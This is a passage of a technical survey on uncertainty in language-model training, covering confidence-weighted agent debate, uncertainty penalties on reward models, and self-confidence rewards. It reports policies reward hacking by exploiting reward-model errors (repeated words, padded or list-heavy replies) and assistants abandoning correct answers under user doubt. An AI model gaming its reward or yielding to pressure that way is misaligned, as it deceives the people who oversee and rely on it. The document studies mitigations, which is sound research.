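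ReConcile weights its agents' final votes by their stated confidence. The agents first discuss a question, and those that disagree see the reasoning of confident peers. Each agent then votes, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. The system recalibrates the stated confidence before weighting the votes because different models use the scale differently. This is the weighted vote described earlier for separate reasoning attempts, except that these agents have read one another's arguments.

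That difference greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. If the votes *v*₁ to *v*ₘ are independent once we know whether an answer is right, each one adds its own amount to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid v_1,\ldots,v_m)}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid v_1,\ldots,v_m)}=\log\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{\Pr(v_j\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(v_j\mid\text{wrong})}$$

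If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first and each agent is right 70% of the time, each independent vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3. When nine independent agents agree, the odds that they are right are about 2,050 to 1, or 99.95%. If one agent answers and the other eight just repeat it, the vote is still nine to nothing, but the probability is only 70%.

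Agents can also agree for the wrong reasons without communicating. Copies of the same model have the same knowledge gaps, and agents that use the same search results can repeat false claims from the same page. Discussion adds social pressure. Lin and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which AI assistants gave up correct answers after a user expressed doubt, and they suggest that a confident message from another agent could have a similar effect. If so, displaying confidence scores in a debate could spread an early mistake faster.

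The same dependence affects rules for ending a debate. A method by Morandi adds up the evidence for the current answer after each round and stops the debate when the total crosses a limit. With error rates of 5% in each direction, the limit is 2.94 in natural logarithms. Each independent vote from the agents above adds 0.85, so four agreeing votes are enough. But if the other three only repeated the first, the real total is 0.85 and the debate has ended far too soon.

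Huang and colleagues, whose work Lin and colleagues review, try to estimate how many votes are independent. Their method reconstructs which agents read which messages, then tests whether each agent would have voted differently without those messages. It discounts the votes that change, which gives an effective number of voters. Another approach is to make the agents' errors less alike from the start, for instance by using different specialists instead of several copies of one general model.

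## Discounting rewards that the reward model is unsure of

A reward model's scores are estimates. When a language model trains on them, their errors don't average out, because training favours high-scoring outputs, and some scores are high only by mistake. In best-of-*n* sampling, for example, a model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is too high by an average of 1.5 with 10 answers and 2.5 with 100.

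Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a policy's probabilities, even with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. The weight of that drift penalty is λ in this section, because β will be the weight of an uncertainty penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known formula for the best policy under a drift penalty to show what errors do. If the reward model's score is the true reward *r*\* plus an error *e*, the best policy for that score is

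$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

If two equally good outputs start with the same probability and the reward model overrates one by 1 point, training makes the overrated one 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, and 55 times as likely at λ = 0.25.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) show an extreme case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. After long training against a small reward model, a policy answered a request for a company that gives back to its community with loops of words such as "quality and quality". The small reward model scored this 7.1, while a larger one that stood in for human preferences scored it −0.9.

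### Subtracting the uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty lowers the scores that have the weakest basis. If r̄ is the mean estimate of an output's reward and σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, the penalized reward is

$$r_{\text{pen}}=\bar r-\beta\sigma$$

Suppose candidate 1 has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, perhaps because it is unlike anything in the training data. Candidate 2 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Candidate 1 wins without a penalty, but with β = 1 the penalized scores are 0.8 and 1.3, so candidate 2 wins. The two tie at 1.4 when β = 0.5. If candidate 1 was the better answer, the penalty has caused a mistake, because it lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs whether they are good or bad.

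The penalty only helps if σ is large where the mean is too high. Suppose three reward models have all learned to overrate long answers. They score a padded answer, whose true reward is 1.0, at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. They score a concise answer, whose true reward is 1.5, at 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7. Without a penalty, the padded answer wins by 1.5 points. Its standard deviation is 0.1 and the concise answer's is 0.2, so any positive β widens its lead, to 1.6 points when β = 1.

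### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble of reward models estimates σ from the disagreement among its members, so it captures epistemic uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed both the value and the limits of this approach in an early test, *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries or assistant replies, they disagreed more than half the time.

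Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to choose summaries, and a larger reward model compared these with the starting model's summaries. Summaries chosen by a typical single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average did slightly better with smaller models on this task, but in general the plain average was the best method or close to it.

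Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. In a second task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Ensemble members' scores can also differ in ways that don't affect how they compare answers. Human comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one member scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, they agree on the difference, yet their scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 2.8. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem with a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's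 scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, warns that developers often overlook this step.

### A distribution over weights or rewards

A Bayesian reward model can estimate σ from a single trained model. Yang and colleagues train theirs with LoRA, which adds small adjustable matrices to a frozen language model. They then apply a Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the added weights move away from their trained values. If the fit barely changes in some direction, the data haven't determined the weights in that direction, and the method gives them a wide normal distribution. An output's score has a large variance if it depends heavily on such directions. Like an ensemble's variance, this variance measures epistemic uncertainty and misses errors that all the plausible weights share. For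 example, it stays small if they all score long answers too highly.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on best-of-*n* sampling, with a reward model of 70 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the training labels and scored the chosen answers. Without a penalty, the larger model's scores for the chosen answers eventually fell as *n* grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or of the variance helped considerably, and the variance perhaps worked slightly better. Squaring increases standard deviations above 1 and shrinks those below 1, so a variance penalty with weight 1 would give the two candidates in the first example scores of 0.56 and 1.46.

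*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead treats the reward itself as uncertain and updates the reward's distribution from a few demonstrations, so users can adjust what the model rewards without retraining it.

A reward model can also learn to predict the spread of ratings directly. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduces URM, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and adds up the variances. The sum is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, or how much people's ratings of the same answer vary. Penalizing it would steer a policy away from answers that divide people, even when their average rating is known accurately. For epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs and can use the largest gap between their scores as the measure.

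They tried two ways of training the spread. Maximum likelihood fits the predicted distribution to the ratings. The alternative draws a random score from the distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the rating *R*. On average, that distance is

$$(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2$$

This is smallest when σ is zero, so any spread left after training doesn't directly estimate how much people disagree. This version was still the more accurate reward model. With one starting model, it scored 89.9 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, compared with 87.6 for the maximum-likelihood version and 88.3 for a version with no spread.

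The survey by Zhang and colleagues classifies URM's control mechanism as a penalty in the training objective. In the URM paper, Lou and colleagues mention penalties but mainly describe a filter that removes examples with highly uncertain scores. Unlike a penalty, which teaches the policy to avoid such outputs, the filter gives it no training signal about them. Lou and colleagues report that training only on low-uncertainty scores gave substantially better results than training on all scores.

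### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty under the same conditions:

- an ensemble of small output networks on one frozen language model
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters
- a Bayesian version of a single linear output layer
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score varies

The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though those using the LoRA or dropout methods had at most 4 billion. They were trained on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each.

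Each method produces an interval of r̄ ± βσ, whose lower end is the penalized reward. The study counts a comparison as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If *w* is the share of comparisons the model gets right, *C*_T the share it gets right with confidence and *C*_F the share it gets wrong with confidence, the ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-w)+0.2w}$$

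Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and that it is confident and right 60% of the time and confident and wrong 5% of the time. Its score is 0.58. If it is confident and wrong 10% of the time instead, its score falls to 0.44.

The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of output networks on one dataset. The model's size and earlier training mattered most. The two methods that use a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

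These rankings come from RewardBench's fixed pairs of answers, and the study didn't train any policies. During training, a policy moves towards unusual outputs that a fixed test may not contain, so the method with the best intervals on RewardBench may not provide the best penalty.

### Using uncertainty during policy training

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the estimated reward r̂ as it is and use its variance to scale the drift penalty. Their objective for each output is

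$$\hat r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The policy can move far towards outputs with reliable scores, but moving towards uncertain ones incurs a large penalty. In a toy problem with three answers, the worst answer had a very uncertain reward estimate. Over 1,000 random sets of estimates, ordinary optimization produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version.

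Banerjee and colleagues derive a best policy proportional to π₀ exp(r̂/*b*σ²), where *b* is a constant, but this formula leaves out a term. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt can't change which policy is best, yet it changes the formula's result. For the two candidates in the first example, r̂/σ² is 1.4 and 37.5, so the formula favours candidate 2. Subtracting 2 from both scores gives 0 and −12.5, so it then favours candidate 1. The correct exponent depends on (r̂ − *m*)/*b*σ², where *m* is a cutoff that is the same for all answers to the prompt and shifts with their scores.

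The language-model experiments included 80 policies trained with each method for every pairing of model and reward. GPT-2 was trained on rewards from an ensemble of ten reward models and evaluated with a separate one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, the rewards came from larger models prompted to give a range of scores between 1 and 100. True rewards consistently varied less among the variance-aware policies.

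This steadiness may come partly from a stronger drift penalty, since a policy that barely moves also gives steady results. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so in the algorithm as written, the penalty's weight is 33, compared with 1 in the ordinary version. In the tests with score ranges, Banerjee and colleagues used the middle of the range as the true reward, which made the average training reward correct by definition. These tests therefore measured stability, not resistance to reward hacking.

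Another option is to divide the reward by its uncertainty. In Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, an action with estimated value μ gets the score

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+w_m\sigma_m+w_h\sigma_h}$$

Here σ_m is the disagreement among several value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and the two weights set how much each counts. The rule works as intended only for positive values. If *w*_m is 1 and the annotators agree, an action with a value of −2.0 and a σ_m of 1.2 scores −0.91. A better and more certain action, with a value of −1.5 and a σ_m of 0.2, scores lower, at −1.25.

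Singha tested the rule on grid worlds and simulated robots, using synthetic annotators and no language models. Some squares in the grids were traps, which gave a tempting reward but weren't the goal. On a 10-by-10 grid, the discount reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274. (Another table for the same grid size gives 141 and 10.) The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2, which Singha attributes to the agent no longer collecting the traps' rewards. But the reward for reaching the goal was 10, so the agent may have avoided the traps without reaching the goal often.

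### Larger ensembles and more cautious starting points

Averaging reward models removes some errors even without a penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for *n* reward models drawn independently from the same distribution. As *n* grows, the true reward of the best possible policy for the models' average score approaches that of a policy trained on the distribution's mean score. The bound on the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√*n*, so using four times as many reward models halves it. The limit is the ideal policy if the reward models are unbiased, because their mean is then the true reward, but if they share a bias, it is a policy trained on the biased reward.

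Suppose each reward model's error on an output has a shared part of 0.5 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.1, but the shared 0.5 remains. Disagreement among the models measures only the independent part, which averaging already reduces. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues gained so little from subtracting the disagreement.

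The theorem guarantees little for ensembles of practical size. If scores lie between −*M* and *M*, the constant in front of the rate can be as large as *e*^(2*M*/λ)/λ, which is about 5 billion for *M* = 1 and λ = 0.1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for its reward. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-*n* sampling came close to the highest possible reward for a given amount of drift, but two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

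The other standard defence is a stronger drift penalty, since a larger λ reduces the effect of reward errors in the first formula. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a stronger penalty in the first of two training stages can increase reward hacking in the second. The team first trained Qwen3-14B on preference data with DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model, using drift weights of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version on grade-school mathematics, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured hacking by how far the reward score outgrew accuracy, added up over the second stage. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with the drift weight.

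This is weak evidence, since three unrelated numbers fall in ascending order one time in six. The second stage's drift weight also depended on the first stage's, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The measure is fragile because it divides the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values and ignores periods when accuracy grew faster, which made up most of the training. For the least conservative version, the gap reached −3 million, as it would if measured accuracy started at zero and later rose to about a third.

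The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a policy's outputs less varied and therefore easier to steer into the reward models' errors. But entropy after the first stage was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and their proof implies that entropy should rise with the drift weight.

The theorem assumes a fixed starting model and a single round of training, so the result doesn't contradict it. The result also doesn't test an uncertainty penalty, because the second stage used the plain average of the reward models. Disagreement among those models rose with the first-stage drift weight, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, so a penalty would have lowered the rewards of the most conservative version the most. But the increase in disagreement is small compared with the rise in measured hacking.

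### Ties and second opinions

Uncertainty can also show that the difference between two scores is too small to act on. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several right answers. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, at −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer. A policy trained on gaps between equally good answers can pick up whatever style or bias causes them.

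Their method uses dropout to estimate the variance of the scores, groups answers with similar scores and gives every answer in a group the same reward. If the two candidates in the first example ended up in one group, they would receive the same reward, whereas a penalty with β = 1 would favour candidate 2. On tests of instruction-following and mathematics, policies trained on grouped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the original scores, and were often much better. However, grouping modestly reduced the reward models' ability to separate good answers from worse ones.

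A system can also use the reward model only for comparisons it is confident about and send the rest to a stronger but slower judge, such as a larger language model or a person. It can, for example, use the judge whenever the intervals overlap. With β = 1, the intervals in the first example run from 0.8 to 3.2 and from 1.3 to 1.7, so that comparison would go to the judge.

Suppose the reward model is confident in 80% of comparisons and is right in 95% of those, but in only 60% of the others. If the system sends the uncertain fifth to the judge, and the judge gets 85% of them right, overall accuracy rises from 88% to 93%. The judge has to be more accurate than the reward model on the uncertain comparisons, just as an expert has to be better than the agent on the cases the agent hands over. If the system also adds the judge's decisions to the reward model's training data, this becomes a form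 of active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples to label.

In this example, the reward model is confident but wrong in 4% of all comparisons, and these are never sent to the judge. That share could grow during training, because the policy gains most from outputs that the reward model confidently overrates. Also sending the judge a random sample of the confident comparisons would help reveal such errors, unless the judge makes them too.

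## Using a model's own confidence as its reward

Several methods from 2025 train a model on questions without known answers and reward it for being certain. This reward is called intrinsic because it comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities. These methods don't need the answer key or tests that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code ordinarily requires. They also don't need people to compare outputs, which a reward model requires even if training discounts its uncertain scores.

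Most of these methods use GRPO, so only differences in reward between responses to the same question affect training. The confidence signal therefore needs to separate correct from incorrect responses to each question, as in weighted voting, and good calibration across questions doesn't help.

### Four rewards

RENT, the method of Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy. If *p*ₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position *t* of a *T*-token response, the reward is

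$$r_{\text{RENT}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution *U* over the vocabulary *V* to the model's distribution:

$$r_{\text{Intuitor}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

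Entropy and self-certainty can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. At one position the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and at another 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, entropy is much lower at the first position (0.17 compared with 0.71), so RENT rewards it more. Self-certainty is higher at the second (2.42 compared with 2.08), because it weights all tokens equally and two of them have probabilities of only 0.001.

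The other two rewards compare final answers. TTRL introduced a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to every response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) introduces EMPO, which groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and rewards each response with its group's share of the samples. If four of seven responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the EMPO rewards are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The average across all seven responses is 0.43, so training reinforces only the responses that give 12. EMPO also skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low, to avoid training on unreliable answers or making the model overconfident.

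### Reported gains

On mathematics, these rewards came close to training with an answer key and sometimes matched it. The majority-vote result below comes from the Intuitor experiments:

| Reward | Model and test | Before | After | Trained with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
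| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics sets | 30.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 50.1% | 54.5% |

Intuitor also seemed to transfer better to other tasks. After Qwen2.5-3B trained with Intuitor only on mathematics, its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. When it trained with the answer key instead, its score fell to 8.5%.

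Some of these gains come from learning how to present an answer. Before Intuitor training, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive text and scored 0.2% on grade-school math problems. Afterwards it scored 71.1%, and it can't have learned all that arithmetic from its own confidence. In the EMPO tests, adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score from 32.1% to 46.8% without any training, a gain about four-fifths as large as EMPO's.

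Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several other rewards. One of them only checked whether the answer was in the right format, and another was a coin flip. These are averages over five tests of mathematics and science:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% |
| Correct format only | 52.8% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
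| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| RENT | 57.7% |

Random rewards produced a gain about a third as large as RENT's. RENT's lead over the majority vote comes entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where RENT scored 27.0% and the majority vote scored 17.2%. On the other four tests, RENT averaged 65.4% and the majority vote averaged 65.6%.

RENT also trained on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, where the test questions were separate, RENT clearly beat the format reward for one of six models, Mistral 7B (49.2% compared with 39.3%). For the other five, the two rewards led to scores within about a point of each other.

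### Turning confidence into preferences

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) describes RLSF, a method that uses a model's confidence to build preference data. For each question, RLSF generates ten responses, each starting with a different one of the ten most probable first tokens and continuing with the most probable token at every step. A response's confidence is the gap between the two highest token probabilities at each position, averaged over the tokens of its final answer. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. RLSF treats the more confident response in a pair as the preferred one, then trains either a reward model for use with PPO or the policy directly with DPO.

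PPO raised Phi-2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 54.5% to 61.1% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.251 to 0.196. Across six combinations of model and test, PPO lowered ECE in four and DPO in only one. The ranking doesn't reward calibration, so any improvement in calibration is a side effect.

In all four mathematics comparisons, policies trained with URM, the uncertainty-aware reward model of Lou and colleagues, were less accurate than both the starting models and the policies trained with the PPO version of RLSF. This happened even though URM chose the better of two mathematical answers 97% of the time, compared with 76% and 81% for RLSF's two reward models. Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce errors if a model is confidently wrong because it lacks a fact.

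### Why these rewards sharpen existing beliefs

Under a drift penalty of weight β (written λ in the previous section), the best policy for a fixed reward *r* is proportional to π₀ exp(*r*/β). If the reward is the log-probability of the output under the starting model, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

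Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 3, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 0.77. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so if the more probable answer had been correct, the same training would have raised accuracy from 60% to 77%.

In practice, training keeps recalculating the reward from the current policy, so the effect builds up. If the reward is the current policy's log-probability, the objective becomes

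$$(1-\beta)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

For any β below 1, this is highest when the policy gives all its probability to the answer that was most likely at the start. The wrong answer's probability would then rise from 0.6 to 1, despite the drift penalty.

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens of a response may not weaken the effect much in practice, even though it lowers the exponent in the first formula from 3 to 1.002 for a 1,000-token response with β = 0.5. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard spread, which magnifies small differences, and many training runs have no drift penalty.

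He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result for majority-vote rewards. Training fully on one fixed vote multiplies the odds of the winning answer by *e*^(1/β), or 7.4 at β = 0.5, which would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.92. Over repeated rounds, the winning answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes some progress. They trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answers rose from 7% to 15% of the samples at the start to 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

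### How training collapses

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different rewards. Accuracy rose early on, and majority-vote training at first matched training with the answer key. But the five rewards went on to fail in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest and didn't collapse in one pass through the data.
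- **Length collapse.** One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is higher for shorter responses. The model learned to give very brief answers.
- **Repetition collapse.** The other two rewards were negative token entropy, as in RENT, and average log-probability. Both improve when the model pads its response with predictable text. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.06.

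Tuning delayed these failures but rarely prevented them. With the most stable settings He and colleagues found for majority voting, collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. A drift penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps. Using more samples per vote made collapse come sooner, because a more reliable vote reinforces the leading answer more consistently.

Results on single problems fit the sharpening account. He et al. trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

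Training on one problem can still help with another. The model was trained separately on each of six problems for which its most confident sample was usually wrong. It then correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong. But these two had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model's confidence already favoured the correct answer on both. The result shows that sharpening on one problem can carry over to others, but it doesn't show that sharpening usually corrects errors.

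This spread may explain how training can beat the starting model's own majority vote. If training only sharpened the distribution of answers to each problem separately, the trained model could not be more accurate than that vote. Yet after majority-vote training on a small set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68.1% of them in a single attempt, while the starting model solved 50.8% by majority vote over 1,024 attempts.

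### Shorter and longer programs

Code is a harder test for these rewards because correct programs can look completely different, which makes voting difficult. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested only rewards based on token probabilities: self-certainty, negative entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the top two probabilities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those from GRPO using real test cases as the reward.

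Early in training, the confidence rewards produced competitive gains. The model trained on negative entropy scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, while ordinary training reached 15.4% at step 100. The score under self-certainty later fell to 9.3%. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10, but by step 100 they had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens under the four confidence rewards, compared with about 5,300 under ordinary training. All four rewards average over tokens, so they don't inherently favor short responses. Responses apparently shrank because short programs with little reasoning contained fewer uncertain tokens.

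The collapse can make responses either longer or shorter, though. In runs reported in an appendix, with the same number of samples per problem, three of the four rewards ended with responses of at least 8,000 tokens after 150 to 170 steps, close to the limit of 8,192. With fewer samples, responses became short instead. A minimum response length would therefore not solve the problem.

Training also made confidence a less reliable sign of correctness. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, and by step 105 it distinguished them less well than in the model trained with test cases. A reward that is informative at the start can therefore become nearly useless later, even as its average value keeps rising.

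Jin and colleagues also tried confidence training as a warm-up. After 50 steps of self-certainty training and 40 of ordinary training, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as with ordinary training alone. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of ordinary training brought it to only 12.0%. A short warm-up might reduce the need for test cases, but showing this would require comparing it with 40 steps of ordinary training and no warm-up.

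### When the early gains are real

Confidence rewards can improve accuracy when the model's more confident responses to a question are usually right. The model must therefore already be able to find the right answer fairly often. Zhang and colleagues found that EMPO made a model more likely to succeed within a few dozen attempts, but the starting model matched or beat it when both were given many more attempts. Training with an answer key showed the same pattern. They conclude that both kinds of training mainly make it easier for the model to use abilities it already has, and they credit much of EMPO's success to Qwen's pretraining.

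The starting model also affects how long the gains last. With majority-vote rewards, He and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from another model's reasoning, remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse to choose a base model, since this test needed no labels and used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training runs.

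RENT also improved a model outside the Qwen family. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on AMC, another mathematics competition, to 33.9%, compared with 26.5% for the format reward. On AIME, however, RENT scored slightly below the format reward (8.2% vs. 8.6%).

A larger model doesn't always take longer to collapse, either. In the mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. But in the code tests, Qwen3-4B, which had received further training, gave the best result for any confidence reward: 41.5% on LiveCodeBench with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% for ordinary training. On a newer set of problems, the two methods scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues also tested random rewards on two other models, where they did about as well as confidence rewards, but didn't test them on Qwen3-4B.

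Small training sets are less likely to cause collapse. He and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps. Sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more consistently did. The researchers suggest that with a small set, the model memorizes a few answers without otherwise changing much. Accuracy on other competition problems improved even when nearly all the majority answers in a 32-problem set were wrong. That gain can't have come from learning the rewarded answers, so it may again reflect format or general sharpening. Small sets don't always prevent collapse, however. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, responses collapsed at around step 70.

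A model can give itself a more reliable reward when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A study by He and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, checked whether it followed the rules and reached the target. With this check as the reward, accuracy rose much more than with average log-probability. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

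### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another family of methods rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. These methods need to know whether each training answer is right. In the basic version, the model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error used in the Brier score:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

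RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method from 2025, uses this reward. A few values show how it works:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\big]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

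The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *c* equals *p*, its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. When confidence is accurate, the average reward is *p*², so the model can earn more only by being right more often. Raising its confidence without improving its answers lowers the reward. A reward based on confidence alone would instead favour a wrong answer given with 90% confidence over a right one given with 50%.

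Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers and stating 0% confidence. The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score, which is log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, is also proper. But if it replaces the Brier term at equal weight, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, earns an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence.

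Training this way requires correct answers, which is its main limitation. Van Niekerk and colleagues raise this objection to *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), which also trains models to express calibrated confidence, and present RLSF as a way to avoid needing those answers. A developer could train on questions with known answers and then use the model's stated confidence on new ones, but that confidence might not stay calibrated on different kinds of question.

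Even when correct answers are available, using a proper scoring rule as the reward doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Xuan and colleagues trained a search agent with this simple reward, and it became well calibrated but inaccurate. Once a model has become very unsure, improving its answers increases its reward only a little.

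## Using uncertainty to decide which steps are trained

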